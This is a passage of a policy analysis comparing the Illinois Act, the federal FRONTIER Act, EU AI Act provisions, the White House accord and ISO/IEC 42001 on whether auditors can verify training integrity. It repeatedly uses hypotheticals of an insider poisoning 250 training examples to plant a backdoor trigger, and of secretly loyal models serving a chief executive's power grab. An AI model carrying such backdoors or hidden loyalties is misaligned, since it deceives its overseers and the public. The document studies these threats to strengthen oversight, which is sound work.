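The Act lists ten topics for the framework, and the closest to training-process integrity is the security of unreleased weights. The framework must describe how the developer protects them from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This clause covers insiders, but it fits someone who breaks into storage and replaces a checkpoint better than someone who poisons the training data. If two reviewers approve a dataset with 250 poisoned examples, the developer could argue that the training run was authorised and so were the resulting changes to the weights.

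Suppose the developer of Cedar, the model from the earlier fine-tuning example, publishes this sentence in its framework: "We use strong access controls to protect our unreleased weights." An engineer then replaces 250 training examples after both reviewers have approved the data. The auditor tests who can open the stored weights, finds no problem with the controls, and may never look at the dataset.

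Suppose the framework also includes this rule: "No data enters a training run unless two people have approved those exact files, and we log the hash of every file the run reads." The same replacement would then breach the framework. The auditor would have a reason to ask for the approvals and logs, and would have to report the breach if it was material.

The penalties discourage developers from writing the second, more precise version. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. Every precise promise adds a way to incur that fine, whereas a vague one adds hardly any risk. The part of the Act that best offsets this is another of the ten topics, how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. If NIST published the training-security standards that Banerjee and Aarne want, a developer would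 have to explain publicly what it does about them, though it could still say that it follows very few.

Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. An executive who suspended the two-approval rule for one training run would therefore have to disclose the change publicly, though possibly only after the run had finished.

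Secret loyalties may fall outside the framework's purpose. Frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helped a chief executive seize power might do none of these, since the executive would oversee it and control the developer. A company could therefore leave such loyalties out of its framework and still comply.

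The incident-reporting rules have a similar limit. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company that discovered a backdoor before it hurt anyone would not have to report it on that ground.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data engineer who notices a strange file may not qualify and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

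### Who sees the Illinois report

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. Those materials should include training logs if the framework contains commitments about training. Otherwise, the developer can argue that the auditor doesn't need them. The clause doesn't mention interviews or direct access to computer systems. Developers may require the auditor to work on their premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

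The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer redacts the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive the redacted copy.

DLA Piper found no provision in the Illinois General Assembly's text that gives any state body an explicit right to the full report. The text does exempt unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. They might get one through a lawsuit or from a developer that volunteers it. This arrangement is badly suited to cases where the auditor suspects the chief executive, because the executive's company receives the findings first and decides how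 much the state can read.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats as cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The bill would create two layers of outside checks.

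The first layer is an annual compliance audit for any frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending during the past three years. Much of the wording matches the Illinois Act, including the undefined term "internal controls", and the audit again tests whether the developer followed its own framework. But auditors would also have a right of access to "personnel" and "systems", so they could interview engineers and inspect the job scheduler directly.

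The bill would also stop developers from deciding alone what goes into a framework. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements covering at least the topics the bill lists, including protecting nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification. The Under Secretary could interpret that as requiring approvals for data, logged hashes and a record of every checkpoint, and each annual audit would then have to test them. This is the most direct route to compulsory verification of training in any of these texts, but it depends on the Under Secretary choosing that interpretation.

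The bill is stricter about tampering than Illinois is. Any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights would be a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. But the bill doesn't specify who can authorise a modification, so a chief executive who ordered secret fine-tuning might claim to have authorised it.

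### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

The second layer applies to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and risk controls were adequate, as well as whether the developer followed the framework. It could therefore object that a framework ignored training data, even if the developer had followed it fully.

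The bill's test of adequacy is loose because controls would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass despite carrying a lot of risk. The bill also defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, which leaves the same doubt about secret loyalties.

Its rules on access and reporting are much stronger than those in Illinois:

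- The company must give the IVO unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems on request. Any security restrictions must be narrowly tailored.
- The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The report must describe any material limit on its access.
- If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to report that.
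- The Under Secretary and the US attorney general can read the full report and its supporting material on request.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check whether earlier findings hold up, and can review redactions that officials consider excessive.

The bill is less clear about the ordinary compliance audit. One clause gives officials a redacted report, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, the clauses appear to give the Under Secretary the whole audit report.

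To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

IVOs would have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that carelessly overlooked a replaced checkpoint would owe nothing, and someone who lost only money could not sue even for wilful misconduct. This would remove the fear of ruinous claims, but it goes further than the narrow protection that Brundage and colleagues propose because it also covers careless auditors, leaving the threat of losing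 their licence to keep them diligent.

The second layer would also take time to begin. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO that same day, the largest developers would have until 30 June 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until December 2028. The duty to hire an IVO starts only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with capacity for a client, so an administration that disliked the duty could delay it indefinitely by not licensing any IVOs.

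### Where the federal bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The House has been slow with AI bills generally. Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That same week, two Democrats, Lori Trahan (a FRONTIER Act cosponsor) and Don Beyer, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

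On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single senator can block such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did. The Senate could still debate the bill and vote on it in the ordinary way. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would keep trying but expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

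Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had also stalled by that day (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two weeks earlier, Senate negotiators had wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Other state bills

New York could restore the audit that it dropped from the RAISE Act. S10373, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026), would require large developers to hire a verifier every year. The verifier would assess whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework needed more detail, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements conflicted with the verifier's findings. Checking the framework for missing detail is valuable because the verifier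 could report that a promise to "protect the weights" was too vague to test.

The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the full report on request. State regulators would decide how much access verifiers get, and from 2029 developers could use only state-accredited verifiers. The bill was not law in July 2026, when DLA Piper found that Illinois had the country's only AI law requiring third-party audits.

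Two California bills from 2025 would regulate or reward auditing without requiring it. SB 813, as first proposed, would let developers seek certification from a state-approved private body in return for some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither version would require a developer to let an auditor see its training records.

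Virginia's legislature considered independent verification organizations (IVOs) in HB 797 and SB 384. SB 384 became law, but it only directs state officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effect it would have.

| Law or bill | Status | Outside audit required? | What the audit checks | Training integrity named? | Who can see the full report, besides developer and auditor? |
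| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | Yes, yearly | The bill's requirements, including the developer's own protocol | Partly: unsafe changes after training | State attorney general, on request |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | — | Partly: unauthorised changes to weights | — |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | — | Similar to SB 53 | — |
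| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from January 2028 | Yes, yearly | The Act's section on frameworks, including the developer's own framework | Partly: unauthorised changes to weights | Nobody has an express right |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | Yes, yearly | The developer's own framework | Partly: unauthorised changes to weights | Apparently the Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Bill | Yes, with reports at least every six months | Whether the framework and risk controls are adequate | Partly, through the framework | Under Secretary and US attorney general, on request |
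| New York S10373 | Not law in July 2026 | Yes, yearly | The developer's own framework, redactions and public statements | No | State regulator and attorney general, on request |
| California SB 813 | Proposed, 2025 | No, voluntary | Certification standards | No | — |
| California AB 1405 | Proposed, 2025 | No | — | No | — |
| Virginia HB 797 | Considered, 2026 | No duty in force | — | No | — |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted as a study | No | — | No | — |

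### Cost and trade secrets

NetChoice, a technology industry group, broadly supported the draft Great American AI Act but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's policy director, argued that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

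Audit fees are a weak objection. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a basic audit costs at most $600,000, which is 0.12 per cent of the Illinois rule's revenue threshold. Even a continuous audit at $5 million a year would cost $15 million over three years, or 0.15 per cent of the $10 billion in spending that helps to define the FRONTIER Act's largest developers. Staff time and slower research could cost far more, and the shortage of qualified auditors could raise fees.

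Low fines may be a bigger problem than high audit fees. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first failure to hire an auditor is $1 million, about the price of a moderately thorough audit, so a developer with something to hide might pay the fine instead. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per day of violation, or $365 million for a full year.

The concern about secrets is more convincing, but both laws address it by allowing on-site review and confidentiality rules. If anything, the Illinois law protects secrecy too much, because it lets the developer decide what the state may read.

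### One national law or many state laws

Developers complain that they will have to satisfy a different law in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) also describes the Illinois Act as part of an emerging patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors propose uniform national standards as the solution, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

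According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state laws that impose new obligations on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It would probably displace the Illinois audit. Verification of training could still improve overall, since the federal bill gives auditors better access and lets officials read more. But it would get worse if the Under Secretary set weak minimum requirements and licensed no IVOs, because the states could no longer fill the gap.

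Illinois has a less drastic way to avoid duplicate audits. Its emergency management agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits. A developer that complies with that federal law then counts as complying with the state's. Illinois could still enforce its own rules if the federal ones became weaker.

### Developers that write their own standards

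Under the Illinois Act, a developer largely writes the standard its auditor applies. A careful company could therefore fail an audit for missing one of its many strict promises, while a careless company could pass by promising little.

Supporters of letting companies write their own frameworks can reply that training methods change faster than laws do, so a statute that specified current procedures might not cover a new method of reinforcement learning. Publishing the frameworks also lets customers and journalists compare them, which puts some pressure on a company whose promises are unusually weak.

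Accounting rules might also push developers to write clearer frameworks. Under the PCAOB's attestation standard, practitioners should decline work with vague criteria. If Illinois auditors followed that standard, a developer with a vague framework might find nobody willing to sign, and would have to write a clearer framework to meet its legal duty. But the Act doesn't name any auditing standard, and a developer could look for a less strict auditor.

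A firmer solution is for the law to set a minimum and let developers choose their methods. Illinois could do this by requiring each developer's framework to cover how it controls and records changes to training data, code, scorers and checkpoints, including changes that executives order. The annual audit would then have to examine those controls, and a developer that left them out of its framework would be breaking the law.

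## European law and voluntary commitments

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document how they trained a model, and the European Commission can demand to see the documentation. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors. Neither the Act nor the promise requires anyone to check that a training run followed a declared process.

### What developers must document

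The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to any developer that sells one in the EU. Article 53 requires the developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process", and give it to regulators on request. The main regulator is the Commission's AI Office.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires a developer's documentation to describe at least the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". If a chief executive secretly had a model trained to favour one person's interests, documentation that left this out would be false. The documentation would also be false if an engineer had tampered with the model without the company's knowledge, but the company wouldn't know it was false.

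The documentation is much less precise than a declared process. The table compares it with the declaration for run 31, the earlier fine-tuning example.

| Declaration for run 31 | Closest item in Annex XI | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the parent checkpoint | Architecture and number of parameters | Which checkpoint training started from |
| Manifest of 2,000,000 examples | Type, source and number of data points; how the developer selected and filtered them | The exact files |
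| Code version and settings | Training methods and main design choices | The version that ran |
| Behaviour document, version 12 | What the model is designed to optimise for | A fixed text to compare with the data |
| Permissions and approvals | None | Everything |
| Checkpoints and logs | Amount of computing and training time | A record of each stage |

Developers can also write the documentation after training, when they can simply describe whatever their staff did.

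Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For text collected from the web, large developers list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken, so a small website with 250 poisoned documents would not appear.

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company in the earlier chip-hours example, with 1.2 × 10²⁵, would exceed that threshold if those operations went into one model. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI also requires a description of any fine-tuning and of the measures for adversarial testing, where these apply. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks,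 report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises. The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure. It could require protection against an insider who replaces a checkpoint, but the article doesn't specify any controls over who may change the training data.

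### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code".

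If the Commission suspected that the documentation for Cedar, the model from run 31, was false, it could request the run's logs, approvals and data manifest to check it. It could then appoint experts to examine the model and the code. It is debatable whether "source code" includes the programs that trained the model, but the Commission could probably obtain them under its wider power to request information.

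A developer that refuses access or sends misleading information faces a fine. According to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026), the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. A company that sent the Commission edited logs could therefore face a far larger penalty than under the Illinois Act, but only if somebody detected the editing.

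The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, the National Law Review reported that month. High-risk systems are a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants, so the postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models.

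The EU AI Act has two gaps that matter for secret loyalties. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a company could use a secretly loyal model internally without documenting it. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems that Forethought's coup scenarios depend on.

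### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that developers who use other methods must show the Commission that their methods are adequate.

The transparency chapter covers the documentation that every developer must keep (European Commission, 2025). Signatories promise to control the quality and integrity of this documentation and protect it from unintended changes. That promise doesn't clearly cover deliberate changes, such as an executive having the record rewritten.

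The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and must include insiders. They promise to run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, and to check training data for signs of tampering. By covering training data, the chapter goes further than the Illinois Act, which mentions only the weights. But it doesn't say how thorough the data check must be, so a filter that misses most well-hidden poisoned data might satisfy it. The background checks would not protect against misconduct by a chief executive.

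Signatories also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The chapter provides for outside security reviews where they are needed, which leaves signatories some say in whether to have one. Any resulting reports go to the AI Office with the signatory's own account of the model's risks.

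Neither the evaluators nor the security reviewers would have to trace a model's checkpoints or compare its training data with an approved manifest. At least once a year, signatories themselves assess whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to make that assessment.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has not committed to the code's requirement to check training data for tampering.

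European law comes fairly close to making verification possible. It requires a written account of training, sets large fines for falsifying that account, and lets a regulator send in experts without the company's consent. But it sets no criteria for a sound training process and doesn't require anyone to test one. Technical standards could supply the criteria. The Commission plans to work with standards bodies on specifications for documentation, evaluation and risk management, according to Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*. If the documentation standard required file hashes and named approvers, the AI Office would have specific details to check.

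### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the European code, did not sign the accord. As Mascellino reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and keep it from hacking into other systems.
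2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The auditor therefore has to determine whether a company's control and monitoring systems are "operating as intended" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Training comes up only as a time when the company should monitor the model. Suppose an engineer replaces 250 examples in run 31 and the company tests every checkpoint for dangerous behaviour. The tests run on schedule and find nothing, because none includes the trigger planted in those examples. The auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring operated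 as intended without asking who approved the data.

As in Illinois, the auditor would have to test the approvals only if the company had listed them among its own controls.

The fourth layer, like the audit committee of a listed company, would be the main check on a chief executive. It would be weaker at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

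### The December timetable

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

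The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist. This could help if they use the time to tell the companies when a standard is too vague to test. But the companies write the standards, and an auditor hired in a hurry by the company it will assess is not in a strong position to reject them.

The statement also makes the auditor's role unclear. In it, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", but under the September accord the auditor assesses monitoring done by others. An auditor who does the monitoring becomes one of the company's controls and can't independently judge whether that control works.

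Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the timetable sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet every December and January deadline with a signed contract, a plan, a set of standards and one board meeting, before the auditor had examined any training runs.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, and so perhaps against those that break a public promise. Trump also seemed doubtful about outside inspection, saying of the models that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and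 get into" them.

Supporters see the accord as a first step. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the Cato Institute, a think tank, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg described it as "a start", and the text allows the measures to be made law later. If that happens, the standards that companies write in January could become the model for the legal ones, so it matters whether any of them mention who may change training data.

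### ISO/IEC 42001 certification

A company may also point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It applies both to a bank that uses a chatbot and to a company that trains frontier models.

To certify a company, an accredited body reviews its documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs.

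The standard has an annex of 38 controls, several of which would help an auditor of training because they cover data quality, records of where data came from, and logs of events in an AI system. A company can leave out controls it considers unnecessary if it explains why. As with a SOC 2 report, the company also chooses which parts of the organisation the certificate covers, so it could leave out its training cluster.

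Even a certificate that covered the cluster would not attest to run 31. The certifier checks whether the company has a working procedure for recording its data, and looks at a few examples. If the company did 500 fine-tuning runs in a year and the certifier picked ten at random, run 31 would have a 2 per cent chance of being among them. If it were picked, the certifier would probably confirm that a data record existed, but would have no duty to hash the files, trace the parent checkpoint back to pretraining, or find out whether the released weights came from that run.

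A certified company can also have lapses. Certifiers usually accept a plan to correct a minor failure and still issue the certificate. This is sensible for a management system that is supposed to improve over time, but less reassuring for model training, where a minor failure could be one dataset used without approval.
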